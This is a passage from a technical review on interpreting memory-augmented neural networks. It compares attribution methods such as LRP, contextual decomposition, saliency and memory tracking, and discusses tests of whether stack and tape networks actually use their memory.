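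$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Each product of a gate and a signal then becomes a product of two sums, which the method multiplies out. Suppose a gate value of 0.5 is made up of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words, and a signal of 3 is made up of 1 from the phrase and 2 from other words. The product is 1.5, and the phrase receives only 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 of it. The remaining 1.2 goes to $\gamma$, including the 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 that arose because the phrase opened the gate for other words. LRP would pass the whole 1.5 to the signal, so the phrase would receive 0.5 and the other words 1.0.

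In a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four earlier methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. On the Stanford film reviews, its word scores correlated at 0.76 with the coefficients of a simpler linear model. Integrated gradients, a refinement of saliency, reached 0.72, and the other methods reached at most 0.51. On Yelp, contextual decomposition's correlation was 0.52, within the range of the other methods (0.34 to 0.56).

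*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the decomposition is only approximate and may divide credit wrongly between a phrase and its interactions with other words. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because doing so hadn't improved their results.

### Two routes through a memory

When an NTM reads from memory, it multiplies addressing weights by cell contents. Both can depend on an earlier input $x$, so the product rule gives the derivative of the readout $r = \sum_i w(i)\,M(i)$ two terms:

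$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x} = \underbrace{\sum_i w(i)\,\frac{\partial M(i)}{\partial x}}_{\text{what the cells contain}} + \underbrace{\sum_i M(i)\,\frac{\partial w(i)}{\partial x}}_{\text{which cells the network reads}}$$

The weights always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0. Subtracting $r$ from every $M(i)$ in the second term therefore changes nothing, and the term equals

$$\sum_i \big(M(i) - r\big)\,\frac{\partial w(i)}{\partial x}$$

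A change of address affects the readout only if the memory cells hold different vectors. If every cell held the same vector, the network would get the same readout from any address.

The same split occurs when the network writes. For one entry of a cell, the NTM's write formula gives

$$\frac{\partial M_t}{\partial x} = (1 - w_t e_t)\frac{\partial M_{t-1}}{\partial x} + w_t\Big(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial x} - M_{t-1}\frac{\partial e_t}{\partial x}\Big) + (a_t - e_t M_{t-1})\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial x}$$

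The first term carries forward effects on the old contents, the middle term covers what the network erases and adds, and the last term covers where it writes. An input can therefore affect a cell's contents just by determining where the network stores another input.

A memory of two cells that hold 2 and −1 shows how the four methods differ. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the readout is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25. If a new input, such as a query, changes both weights to 0.5 and leaves the cells unchanged, the readout falls by 0.75 to 0.5, and the new input is responsible for the entire change.

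LRP's gate rule doesn't cover addressing weights, but they act as gates, since they lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of each cell gets through. If they receive no relevance, a readout of 0.5 passes 1.0 to the inputs that wrote the first cell and −0.5 to those that wrote the second. Before the query, the same rule would have given 1.5 and −0.25. The query caused this change but receives no relevance, so the change appears in the scores of inputs that the network had stored earlier.

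Contextual decomposition has a similar limitation. If someone extended it to memory reads, the query's effect on the weights would always multiply contents that came from other inputs. The method would assign all of these products to $\gamma$, so the query's own score would be zero.

Erasing the query would restore the old weights and reveal the full effect of −0.75. Saliency also registers the effect, but only approximately. Let $d$ be the difference between the two cells' scores before the softmax. The first weight is then $\sigma(d)$, and the slope of the readout with respect to $d$ is

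$$w(1)\,w(2)\,\big(M(1) - M(2)\big)$$

The query lowers $d$ from about 1.10 to 0, where the slope of the readout with respect to $d$ is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75. Multiplying this slope by the change in $d$ gives −0.82, which is fairly close to the actual change in the readout. But when the weights are 0.999 and 0.001, the slope is only 0.003, even though swapping them would change the readout by almost 3. Saliency is therefore least informative about addresses when nearly all the weight is on one cell.

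| Method | Credit to the query in the example (true effect −0.75) |
|---|---|
| Saliency | Slope of 0.75, which predicts a change of −0.82 |
| Erasure | −0.75 |
| LRP with no relevance for weights | 0 |
| Contextual decomposition, extended to reads | 0, with the effect counted under $\gamma$ |

Assigning no relevance to gates caused little trouble in LSTMs, perhaps because every word enters both the gates and the candidate value, and can still receive relevance through the candidate value. Arras and colleagues found that negations such as "not" still received relevance under this rule, with a sign that depended on the words that followed.

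In a memory-augmented network, some inputs may act almost entirely through addresses. In string reversal, for example, the end marker only switches the idealised network described earlier from pushing to popping. If the action probabilities receive no relevance, the marker receives none either, even though the network would not begin its answer without it.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. LRP correctly attributes the information in the readout to the stored inputs, so its scores are a reasonable guide to where an output's content came from, but they are poor at explaining why the network gave that output rather than another.

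The same choice came up for state-space models, which update their state by a largely linear rule. In Mamba, a state-space language model, the input helps to set the parameters that control what the state keeps, takes in and outputs. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found in *MambaLRP* that standard propagation rules did not preserve the total relevance when applied to Mamba. Among other changes, they treated these input-dependent parameters as constants during the backward pass. This helps to preserve the total, but an input then receives no credit through them for its influence on what the state keeps or outputs.

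### Tracking what a network wrote and read

Unlike an ordinary hidden state, an external memory also offers a record of every write and read. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020) used this record in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* to explain the predictions of a simplified DNC. They said they knew of no earlier method for explaining the predictions of memory-augmented networks.

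The main task was the Story Cloze Test, in which a network reads four sentences, called premises, and chooses between two endings. The DNC had an LSTM controller with 128 units and a memory of 512 cells. Its test accuracy was 72.1%, the same as an LSTM baseline from earlier work.

La Rosa and colleagues first tried LIME, a general-purpose method that removes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Across the dataset, LIME gave most of the weight to words in the candidate endings and usually gave the premises weights close to zero. It also took about 15 minutes per story. The researchers accepted that changing an ending changes the prediction, but they wanted to know which premise had led the network to its choice.

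The premises probably mattered, although LIME's result could be read otherwise. In later tests, the network often selected a different ending when only one premise was left in the story. Individual words in the premises may have had little effect while the premises together had a large one, but the endings may also have changed because the network was never trained on one-sentence stories.

Their own method has three steps:

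1. While the network reads the premises, the method records which cells receive more than the average write weight and links them to the current word.
2. While the network processes the ending it will choose, the method records the most strongly read cells at each step.
3. It then counts how many of these reads go to cells linked to each premise and ranks the premises accordingly.

La Rosa (2020), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives a small example. The words of the first premise are in cells 1 to 3, those of the second in cells 4 and 5, those of the third in cell 6, and those of the fourth in cells 7 and 8. If the network reads cells 2, 3, 5, 1, 5 and 7, it reads from the first premise three times, the second twice, the third never and the fourth once.

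La Rosa and colleagues had to simplify the DNC to make these links meaningful. They stopped it from choosing write locations by content, so that it would overwrite cells as little as possible, and dropped the record of writing order for efficiency. They also stopped feeding the readout back into the controller, because otherwise each new state would mix in whatever the network had just read (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021, *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*). Their results therefore don't show that tracking would work on a standard DNC, which has all three features.

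To test the ranking, they gave the network only one premise and checked how often it chose the same ending as with the full story. The premise was either the one with the most reads (best), the one with the fewest (worst) or a random one. The averages over ten training runs were:

| Premise given | Training set | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
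| Worst | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |

The order is the same on all three sets, so reads carry information about which premises matter, but the differences are modest. With two endings to choose from, guessing would reproduce the original prediction about half the time. La Rosa and colleagues call the best premises "prime implicants", a term for a minimal set of facts that is enough to determine an outcome. The term seems too strong, because on the test set the best premise alone failed to reproduce the prediction in more than a third of cases.

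The ranking also depends on how many cells the method records at each step. On the development set, the best premise reproduced 75.6% of predictions when the method recorded only the most strongly read cell. When it recorded every cell with an above-median weight, the best premise reproduced 40.0%, below the 48.9% for the worst premise.

La Rosa and colleagues also tested the network with random weights. The best and worst premises scored 56.0% and 55.4%, so the ranking depends on what the network has learned. When they trained a network on shuffled labels, the order reversed, with 51.8% for the best premise and 62.8% for the worst. They suggest that this network had learned to choose the ending least similar to what it read from memory. If so, frequent reads from a premise counted against an ending, which can't be inferred from the number of reads alone.

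Their other task was a T-shaped maze. An agent walked down a corridor of 25 steps and saw a symbol at each one, then had to turn north or south at the junction. A number at the start told the agent which one of the symbols gave the right direction. La Rosa and colleagues checked whether the relevant step was linked to one of the two cells the agent read most strongly at the junction. It usually was, and the match improved as the agent got better at the task.

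In the maze, the two routes involve different inputs. The relevant symbol supplies the content of the answer, while the number at the start determines which symbol to use. If the agent uses the number to look up the symbol, tracking will find the symbol, but it will find the number only if the agent also reads the cell where the number is stored. La Rosa and colleagues counted two cells instead of one partly to allow for this.

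### Do read weights explain a decision?

Memory tracking assumes that the cells a network reads most strongly matter most to its decision. Researchers had already argued about this assumption for attention weights, which resemble an NTM's read weights. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky considered attention an important way to explain networks, at least for tasks that match parts of the input to parts of the output, such as translation. Murdoch and colleagues objected that attention is only an indirect sign of importance. A weight doesn't show which class a word supports or how it interacts with other words, and in their view nobody had evaluated attention weights as explanations.

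Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks with attention. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of input importance. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also replace the learned weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They concluded that attention weights shouldn't count as the explanation of a prediction.

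In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that another possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input without changing the rest of the network, even though the two had been trained together. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained entire networks to make similar predictions with different weights, these weights guided a simpler model less well than the original ones. On some datasets, though, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

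The readout formula for an external memory settles part of this dispute. If two cells both contain 2, any division of weight between them gives a readout of 2. Different weights with the same readout therefore show only that the cells were interchangeable for that read, not that the network ignored the memory.

But a high read weight doesn't prove influence either. In the 2021 discussion paper, La Rosa and colleagues edited a story about two people who meet through an online game and fall in love. The network was 89% confident in the correct ending. The four premises had received 4%, 21%, 36% and 39% of the reads:

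| Change to the story | Confidence in the correct ending |
|---|---|
| None | 88.95% |
| Second premise (21% of reads) | 88.95% |
| Third premise (36%) | 77.68% |
| Fourth premise (39%) | 60.65% |
| Third and fourth premises | 36.98% |

The second premise received a fifth of the reads, yet changing it made no difference. Changing either the third or the fourth lowered the network's confidence, but the network chose the other ending only when both were changed. Their combined effect was 52 points, more than the 40-point sum of their separate effects, so a list of separate scores could not fully describe it. These results come from a single story, and the edits replaced premises with new statements, some of them contradictory, rather than erasing them.

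A further difficulty is that one cell can contain several inputs. In an NTM that writes before it reads, it is possible to calculate exactly how much each write contributes to a readout. The add vector $a_s$ from step $s$ enters the readout at step $T$ with the factor

$$\sum_i w^{\text{read}}_T(i)\; w^{\text{write}}_s(i) \prod_{u=s+1}^{T} \big(1 - w^{\text{write}}_u(i)\,e_u\big)$$

In the two-cell example at the start of this report, the old item contributed (0.09, 0) to the readout of (0.09, 0.82), and the new item contributed (0, 0.82). So attribution can still work when items mix within cells, as long as someone has recorded all the weights.

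Tracing a write back to an input is harder, because each write comes from the controller, whose state already reflects many earlier inputs. La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024), reports that tracking works less well for single words than for whole premises. The highest scores sometimes go to the punctuation at the end of a sentence, because consecutive states of an LSTM contain similar information.

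His later design, Memory Wrap, avoids this by storing separate examples instead of steps in a sequence. It classifies an image by comparing it with a set of other images. The network encodes each of these independently into its own cell, so every cell has a clear source. Many cells receive a weight of exactly zero and add nothing to the readout. The design suits only tasks in which the stored items don't depend on one another.

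Finally, information in the controller can bypass the memory, because the controller's state also reaches the output directly, both in the framework of Wang and colleagues and in the simplified DNC. La Rosa and colleagues discouraged this shortcut by randomly dropping parts of the controller's output during training. When they set the LSTM's output to zero in the trained network, accuracy on the story task fell only from 72.1% to 68.8%, which suggests that the memory supplied most of the information used for the answers. But these accuracies are averages over many stories, and in 2021 they acknowledged that the network might not use its memory for some predictions and that it is hard to tell when this happens. In those cases, the reads would still rank the premises, even though they had no part in the decision.

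## How can one tell whether a network uses its memory at all?

A recurrent controller has its own state, so a network with an external memory may solve a task without using that memory. An LSTM controller could reverse a short string using only its cells while pushing and popping vectors that never affect the answer. A plot of the stack might still look orderly, and the accuracy would be the same whether the network kept the string in its cells or on the stack.

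### Controllers that store the string themselves

Hao and colleagues gave the same stratified stack to two kinds of controller, a single linear layer with no state of its own and an LSTM with a state of 10 numbers. They trained ten networks per condition on 800 pairs of input and output strings, stopping when accuracy on 100 further pairs had not improved for five passes through the data. They tested each network on 1,000 new strings, roughly twice as long as the training strings.

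| Task | Controller | Stack | Median test accuracy | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Linear | Yes | 100.0% | 49.3–100.0% |
| Reversal | LSTM | Yes | 71.0% | 67.2–73.7% |
| Reversal | LSTM | No | 68.6% | 64.8–73.3% |
| Brackets | Linear | Yes | 80.3% | 59.9–83.2% |
| Brackets | Linear | No | 60.5% | 59.9–60.7% |
| Brackets | LSTM | Yes | 86.8% | 85.8–88.9% |
| Brackets | LSTM | No | 85.8% | 83.5–88.0% |

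In the reversal task, the linear controller could store the string only on the stack. Plots of a successful network show it pushing each symbol and later popping them to produce the output. When Hao and colleagues changed the task so that the output left out some symbols, the controller pushed only the symbols that belonged in the output. However, the worst of the ten runs did no better than guessing, so a controller may fail to learn to use its stack even when it has nowhere else to store the string.

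The LSTM gained only 2.4 points from the stack, and the two ranges almost coincide. It pushed and popped uniformly, even when it had to start answering. If the push and pop strengths are equal and constant, each pop removes exactly the vector pushed one step earlier, and the stack never holds more than one item. Hao and colleagues concluded that the LSTM tended to rely on its own state rather than the stack, even though this did not work well on longer strings.

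The bracket task used two bracket types, and only predictions of closing brackets counted. Here the stack raised the linear controller's median from 60.5% to 80.3%, so these networks clearly benefited from it. But the network that Hao and colleagues plotted never popped. When a stratified stack receives a vector at full strength, that vector hides everything beneath it, and the readout is simply the vector just pushed:

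$$r_t = v_t = \sigma\big(W_v\,[x_t,\, r_{t-1}] + b_v\big)$$

A network that pushes at full strength and never pops follows the update rule of a plain RNN, with the readout in place of the hidden state. It therefore uses its memory, but not as a stack. Hao and colleagues describe this strategy as using the top of the stack as unstructured memory.

They suggest that training gives little reason to do otherwise. Few training examples require full use of a stack, and a controller can improve gradually by relying on unstructured memory, whereas a stack-based procedure helps little until the network has learned most of it. In the bracket training data, for example, 43.8% of closing brackets came directly after their partners, so a network with no memory could reach about 72% accuracy by predicting those and guessing the rest.

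### How far the preference depends on training

An LSTM controller can learn to use a stack for reversal, the same task on which Hao and colleagues saw the stack go unused. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On reversal, an LSTM with a superposition stack averaged 94.0% over ten runs, and the best run reached 100%. Without a stack, the average was 59.5%.

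The amount of training is one possible reason. Delétang and colleagues trained for a million steps with 128 newly generated strings per step, whereas Hao and colleagues used 800 pairs in total. String length may matter too. Delétang and colleagues found that stack-augmented RNNs trained to reverse only strings shorter than about 10 symbols failed on longer ones, apparently because the networks had memorised the short strings. Hao and colleagues' training strings averaged 10 symbols. The two stack designs also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

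More training doesn't make a network use a stack it doesn't need. Das and colleagues had seen a network ignore its stack on parity, the task of telling odd counts from even ones. On the same task, the stack networks of Delétang and colleagues used only pops and no-ops. The stack was always empty, so the pops had no effect. The controllers had learned a small finite automaton and needed no other storage.

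Average scores would have hidden this. On parity, the stack's small apparent benefit could come from a single unlucky run of the plain RNN. The networks with a stack averaged 100% and the plain RNNs 95.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points for the plain RNNs. That mean and standard deviation fit nine perfect runs and one at about 55%.

In other tasks, a network used its memory in ways that a search for clean pushes and pops would miss. One task was to sort strings made of five different symbols, which requires counting each symbol. The stack network mixed pushes with no-ops, which let it add updated counts while keeping earlier ones. After the input ended, it mixed pops with no-ops to count down. Its best score was 78.1%, compared with 27.9% for an RNN without a stack. An LSTM scored 99.3% without a stack and 99.2% with one.

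In another task, the network received a string twice in a row with one symbol hidden and had to fill in that symbol. A network with a nondeterministic stack solved this perfectly, even when Delétang and colleagues reduced the stack to a single cell, so it didn't need the stack's depth. They suspect that it kept a mixture of values in that cell to supplement the controller's memory.

### Networks that do seem to use their memory

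*Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* reports a much larger benefit on two bracket types than Hao and colleagues found. The networks were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 52 to 100, where they had to predict every symbol that could come next at each step. The median plain LSTM got 1.02% of the test strings right, while the median RNN with a stack got 100%. The plain RNN got none right in any of ten runs.

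The contrast with Hao and colleagues is partly due to the scoring, since here a single wrong prediction made the whole string count as wrong. A string of 70 symbols has 35 closing brackets. If a network predicts each with 86% accuracy and its errors are independent, it will get all 35 right only about 0.5% of the time, a weakness that is hard to see when accuracy is averaged over predictions.

The plots agree with the scores. A simplified NTM made room at the front of its memory and inserted a value there for each opening bracket, then moved the contents back for each closing bracket. It also used a distinctive value, about 0.45, to mark an empty stack. The controllers had only eight hidden units, so they probably could not have handled such long strings without the memory.

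A network trained on real text can use its memory systematically even when the memory doesn't improve its performance. In *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks*, Merrill, Khazan and colleagues (2019) trained language models on Wikipedia and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. An LSTM reached 91.69 and an LSTM with a stack 92.81, so the stack brought no gain. Yet the stack model's push strengths varied with grammar, clustering around 0.5 for nouns and usually exceeding 2.5 for verbs. They were also higher for verbs that take an object than for verbs that don't.

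Merrill and colleagues then used the push strengths to build sentence trees. They split each sentence at the word with the highest push strength and split the resulting parts the same way. These trees had an F1 score, a measure of overlap, of 31.2 against trees drawn by experts. Trees that always branch to the right scored 13.1.

This shows that the push strengths contain grammatical information, but not that the stack influenced the predictions. The push strength is computed from the controller's output. If that output differs between nouns and verbs, the strengths could differ too, even if the rest of the network did not use the readout. A useful control would be to build trees from an untrained function of the same controller output. A score close to 31.2 would mean that the trees reflect grammatical information in the controller's output rather than how the network uses its stack.

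A separate task gives somewhat better evidence that the stack mattered. The networks had to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, and overall accuracy was about 98.9% with or without a stack. But in sentences with four other nouns between the subject and the verb, the best stack network reached 85.56% and the LSTM 78.61%. Such sentences are so rare that they barely affect the average.

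NTMs trained to translate have scored close to attention networks and learned a similar procedure. They write an encoding of each source word to the next memory cell, then find the encodings by content while they produce the translation. This pattern looks purposeful, but a large LSTM controller could hold some of the same information, so the addresses alone don't show how much of the translation depends on what the network reads.

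### Making the shortcut less attractive

*Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) proposes a way to push a DNC towards its memory during training. The method, called bypass dropout, is of the same kind as the one La Rosa and colleagues used. It multiplies the controller's direct contribution to the output by a vector of random zeros and ones at each step:

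$$y_t = W_h\,(b_t * h_t) + W_r\, r_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the random vector, and the equation leaves out scaling and other details. Because any entry of $h_t$ may fail to reach the output, training encourages the network to send information through the memory. The dropout probability sets the strength of this pressure, and the controller keeps its full size.

Bypass dropout encourages a network to pass information through its memory, but the network may still not use the memory for storage. Because a DNC writes before it reads, a recurrent controller could keep a whole sequence in its own state, write the next answer to a memory cell and read it back within the same step. The memory would then hold nothing for longer than one step. A network trained with bypass dropout therefore still needs testing.

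### What retraining, blanking and exchange measure

The simplest test is to train a second network without the memory and compare the scores. This shows whether the architecture benefits from a memory on that task, under that training procedure. It doesn't show what a given trained network does, because the second network has different weights and may have learned to solve the task differently.

Comparing a network with one trained without a memory can understate or overstate how much the network relies on its memory. A controller trained without a memory may learn to store everything itself, so its score stays high even if the original network relied entirely on its memory. The memory may also help most networks but not the one under study. In the bracket experiments of *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, LSTMs with a stack had a median score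 of 98.25%, but the worst of them scored 2.78%, less than the best LSTM without a stack (4.10%).

The result also depends on which memory the researcher adds. In *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, DuSell and Chiang (2022) measured a perplexity of 125.90 for an LSTM on a standard set of newspaper text, and perplexities from 120.12 to 128.11 when they added stacks of various designs and sizes. Each figure came from the best of ten runs on validation data. Someone who tried only one of these stacks might have concluded that a stack helps, or that it does harm.

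Blanking tests the trained network itself by replacing the readout with zeros, leaving all the weights unchanged, and measuring how much accuracy falls. But the network may never have received a zero readout at that point in training. The stack of Hao and colleagues stores vectors whose entries all lie between 0 and 1, so a readout of exactly zero means the stack is empty. Blanking the readout in the middle of a string therefore both withholds information from the controller and falsely signals that the stack is empty.

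A fall in accuracy can even occur when the readout never carried any information. Suppose a network answers yes whenever

$$4h + 10r - 5 > 0$$

where $h$ is 1 or −1 and contains the answer, and the readout $r$ is 0.5 on every input. The last two terms cancel, so the network is always right. With $r$ set to 0, the score is −1 or −9 and the answer is always no. If yes and no are equally common, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, although the memory only supplied a constant. Replacing the readout with its average would avoid this particular error.

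Exchange replaces the readout with one from another input. In the example above, this would change nothing, since every readout is 0.5. If the output changes, the readout must contain something that varies between inputs and affects the output. Specifying the expected change in advance makes the test stronger. After "([", the bracket network should predict "]" as the next closing bracket, but with the readout from a run on "((", it should predict ")".

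The two runs need to match in other respects. If they differ in length, one controller might be storing symbols while the other is already answering. If bracket strings differ in depth, the controller and the readout may give conflicting information about whether any bracket is still open. Such combinations can be as unusual for the network as a blank readout, so an error then shows little about the memory's contents. The readout should also be replaced everywhere it is used, both in the output and as input to the controller.

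A good test also needs a realistic estimate of the largest possible effect. If a network relies entirely on its stack to reverse random bits, replacing all the stack's readouts with those from another random string should lower accuracy to about 50%, not zero, because about half the bits will match by chance.

The replacement should keep the readout's full precision. DuSell and Chiang trained a network to reverse strings drawn from an alphabet of 40 symbols, although its stack used only three types of symbol. The readout was a list of six probabilities, and its values formed a separate cluster for each of the 40 symbols. Rounding the readout to the most probable stack symbol would have destroyed most of this information.

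### When the controller has a copy

Blanking and exchange can both miss a memory that the network uses alongside its controller. Suppose the controller and the memory each hold a copy of the answer, $c$ and $m$, with the value 1 for yes and −1 for no. The network computes the probability of yes as $\sigma(2c + m)$. For an input whose answer is yes, the results are:

| Change to the network | Probability of yes | Answer |
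|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | Yes |
| Blank the readout | 0.88 | Yes |
| Exchange it for the opposite readout | 0.73 | Yes |
| Remove the controller's copy only | 0.73 | Yes |
| Remove the controller's copy and exchange the readout | 0.27 | No |

The probabilities show that the network uses its memory, even though accuracy stays at 100% after either change to the readout. When the controller's copy is removed, the network can still answer correctly from memory alone, and exchanging the readout then reverses its answer.

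Retraining the network without its memory has a similar problem. The controller learns during retraining to make up for the missing memory, whereas without retraining it can use the copy it already has of the memory's contents. Either can make the memory look unused, so a good score without the memory is weak evidence that the original network didn't use it.

Removing the controller's copy is harder than blanking a readout, because the controller also needs its state to decide when to read or write. Setting the whole state to zero could stop the network from working for reasons unrelated to storage. Replacing it with the controller state from a matched run at the same stage is safer. The information came from the controller if the output then matches the other run's input, and from the memory if it still matches the original input.

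### In what order to run the tests

The first step is to record the memory operations, which takes little effort and can sometimes settle the question. The parity network never pushed anything onto its initially empty stack, so the stack could not have carried information about the input. If the network does write, the next step is to exchange readouts between matched runs and record probabilities as well as answers. Blanking the readout, with zeros and with its average, then shows whether the network depends on receiving a normal value. Exchanging the controller's state tests whether the controller holds a second copy of the stored information. Retraining without the memory, over several runs, comes last because it takes the most compute and tests whether the task requires the memory rather than whether this network uses it.

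| Readout exchange | Blanking | Retraining without memory | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output follows the donor | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The network uses the readout's content, and the controller doesn't easily learn to replace it |
| Output follows the donor | Accuracy falls | No loss | The network uses its memory, but a controller can learn the task alone |
| Output follows the donor | No loss | Either | The controller has a copy that it relies on only when the readout is blank |
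| No effect | Accuracy falls | Either | The network needs a readout of normal size but not its content |
| No effect | No loss | Accuracy falls | The controller has a copy, the memory helped only during training, or the retrained runs were unlucky |
| No effect | No loss | No loss | The network probably doesn't use its memory, unless the controller has a copy |

Even when the output follows the donor's readout, the memory might only be passing on what the controller wrote a moment earlier. To check, the researcher can clear the memory of everything from previous steps just before each write. If the answers remain correct, the controller was storing the information. If not, the memory was storing something the network needed, and the researcher can test what it was by swapping the contents of single cells.

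Researchers should break the results down by input, especially by length. A controller with room for eight symbols might reverse short strings on its own and need the stack only for longer ones. If most test strings are short, even a correctly run exchange would show almost no average effect, although the network could not reverse a 20-symbol string without its stack.

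## How can the function of a memory module be isolated?

A network that depends on its memory may use it to store inputs or intermediate results, or just to pass on a value the controller also has. Wang and colleagues probably made the most direct attempt to find out which. They replaced one memory with another while keeping the rest of the network constant, wrote down the program each network seemed to have learned, and checked that program against the contents of individual memory cells.

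### One controller, two memories

Memory-augmented networks differ in so many ways that comparing two published designs doesn't isolate the effect of the memory. If a stack network with a feedforward controller outperforms an NTM with an LSTM controller, the reason could be the memory, the controller or the path from the readout to the output. Wang and colleagues therefore gave both of their networks the same LSTM controller and the same connections. One network had a superposition stack, and the other had the NTM's array of cells, which they call a tape. They used a plain RNN and an LSTM without external memory as baselines.

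This removes several differences, but the two memories still choose their actions differently. The tape's keys, shifts and write vectors all come from the controller's state. The stack's action probabilities come from the current input and a small learned filter over neighbouring stack cells. The stack module therefore has its own trained weights, and items deep in the stack can influence its next action. The tape's controller receives information about the memory only through the readout. The stack can also pop several items, or empty itself completely, in one step.

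If the stack network does better, the explanation could be its last-in, first-out order, its multiple pops or its way of choosing actions. One could test the last explanation by training a second stack whose actions come from the controller, as in Joulin and Mikolov's original design, and a second tape whose actions come from its cells and the input. If both stacks did well and both tapes did badly, the way of choosing actions would be an unlikely explanation.

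Wang and colleagues also don't mention repeating their training runs, although Hao and colleagues' results on reversal varied widely from run to run.

### Reversing a sequence

In the first task, the networks read a sequence of random nine-bit vectors and had to output them in reverse order. Wang and colleagues trained them on sequences of up to five vectors and tested them on up to ten, counting an answer as correct only if every vector was right. Both memory networks generalised beyond the training lengths, and the stack network learned faster.

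To find out how the two networks worked, the researchers generated 500 sequences of equal length in which each vector encoded a number from 1 to 9. They averaged the controller's gates and the memory operations over all 500 sequences. In both networks, the memory operations during output were the opposite of those during input, which suggested a program for each network.

The tape network would write the first vector to cell 17 and move forward one cell at a time. Five vectors would fill cells 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1. At the end marker, it would read backwards from the last cell it had written, through cells 1, 0, 19, 18 and 17. The stack network would push all the vectors, then repeatedly output the top one and pop it.

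To check these programs, Wang and colleagues collected the contents of one cell at one step from all 500 runs and labelled each vector with the value the program should have stored there. They then plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They considered the program reasonable if vectors with the same label formed compact clusters.

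For example, the program places the second input in cell 18 of the tape at the second step. The researchers found clear clusters when they labelled the cell's contents by the second input, but mixed labels when they used the first input, so the clusters depend on choosing the right label. This test is easy to pass, though, because the inputs were random and the first input therefore had nothing to do with the cell's contents.

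### Arithmetic modulo 10

In the second, harder task, the networks read an expression such as 8 + 6 × 3 / 2 − 4 one symbol at a time and had to give its value. The symbol "/" means modulo, the remainder after division, so 8 / 2 is 0. × and / take priority over + and −, and the network keeps only the last digit of every intermediate result. All results therefore lie between 0 and 9, which gives many examples of each value to examine.

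Wang and colleagues trained the networks on 80,000 expressions with up to 14 low-priority operators (+ and −) and validated them on 20,000 expressions with up to 20. Only the stack network generalised. The accuracy of the others fell quickly as the number of these operators grew, although the tape network still did better than the LSTM. The plain RNN did extremely badly.

The researchers measured difficulty by the number of low-priority operators because each one interrupts the calculation and, in their view, adds to the memory burden. But a left-to-right calculation needs no more storage for 20 such operators than for two. It has to keep a running total, the pending + or −, the value of the current term and sometimes a pending × or /. Counting the possible combinations gives

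$$\underbrace{10 \times 2}_{\text{after + or −}} + \underbrace{10 \times 2 \times 10}_{\text{after a numeral}} + \underbrace{10 \times 2 \times 10 \times 2}_{\text{after × or /}} = 620$$

A finite automaton with at most 620 states can therefore evaluate expressions of any length, and its state carries less than ten bits of information. An LSTM with 100 units should be able to store that much. So the stack network's success shows that it learned a more reliable procedure, but not that the task required a stack.

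Wang and colleagues again generated 500 inputs for the analysis, all with the same pattern of numerals and operators as the example above. The controller's gates peaked at + and −. At these symbols, the probability of a push fell to zero and the expected number of pops rose to about three, which emptied the stack. Within a term, the network pushed at every × and /.

Wang and colleagues inferred from these averages a program that splits its storage between the controller and the stack. The table traces this program through the example, with steps numbered from 0. Results above 9 are reduced to their last digit.

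| Step | Symbol | Current term | Total | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | + | 8 | 8 | empty |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 + 6 → 4 | 4 |
| 3 | × | 6 | back to 8 | (6, ×), 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 × 3 → 8 | 8 + 8 → 6 | 6 |
| 5 | / | 8 | back to 8 | (8, /), 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 / 2 = 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 |
| 7 | − | 0 | 8 | empty |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 |

At step 2, the program adds the 6 to the 8 before it reads the × sign, so it also keeps the old total. At step 3, it returns to that total and pushes the 6 and the × sign onto the stack as a pair. At step 4, it reads this pair from the stack, multiplies 6 by the new numeral 3 and adds the result to the old total. It handles the pair (8, /) the same way, and the final answer is 4.

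Wang and colleagues checked two cells as before. At step 2, the top of the stack clustered by the running total, which is 4 in the example, but showed no clear clusters when labelled by the latest numeral alone. At step 3, it clustered by the pair of numeral and operator.

### How much the clusters establish

Wang and colleagues judged the clusters by eye, and t-SNE plots can make clusters look much more distinct than they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measure separation with the silhouette score. For a point at an average distance $a$ from the rest of its own group and $b$ from the nearest other group, the score is

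$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

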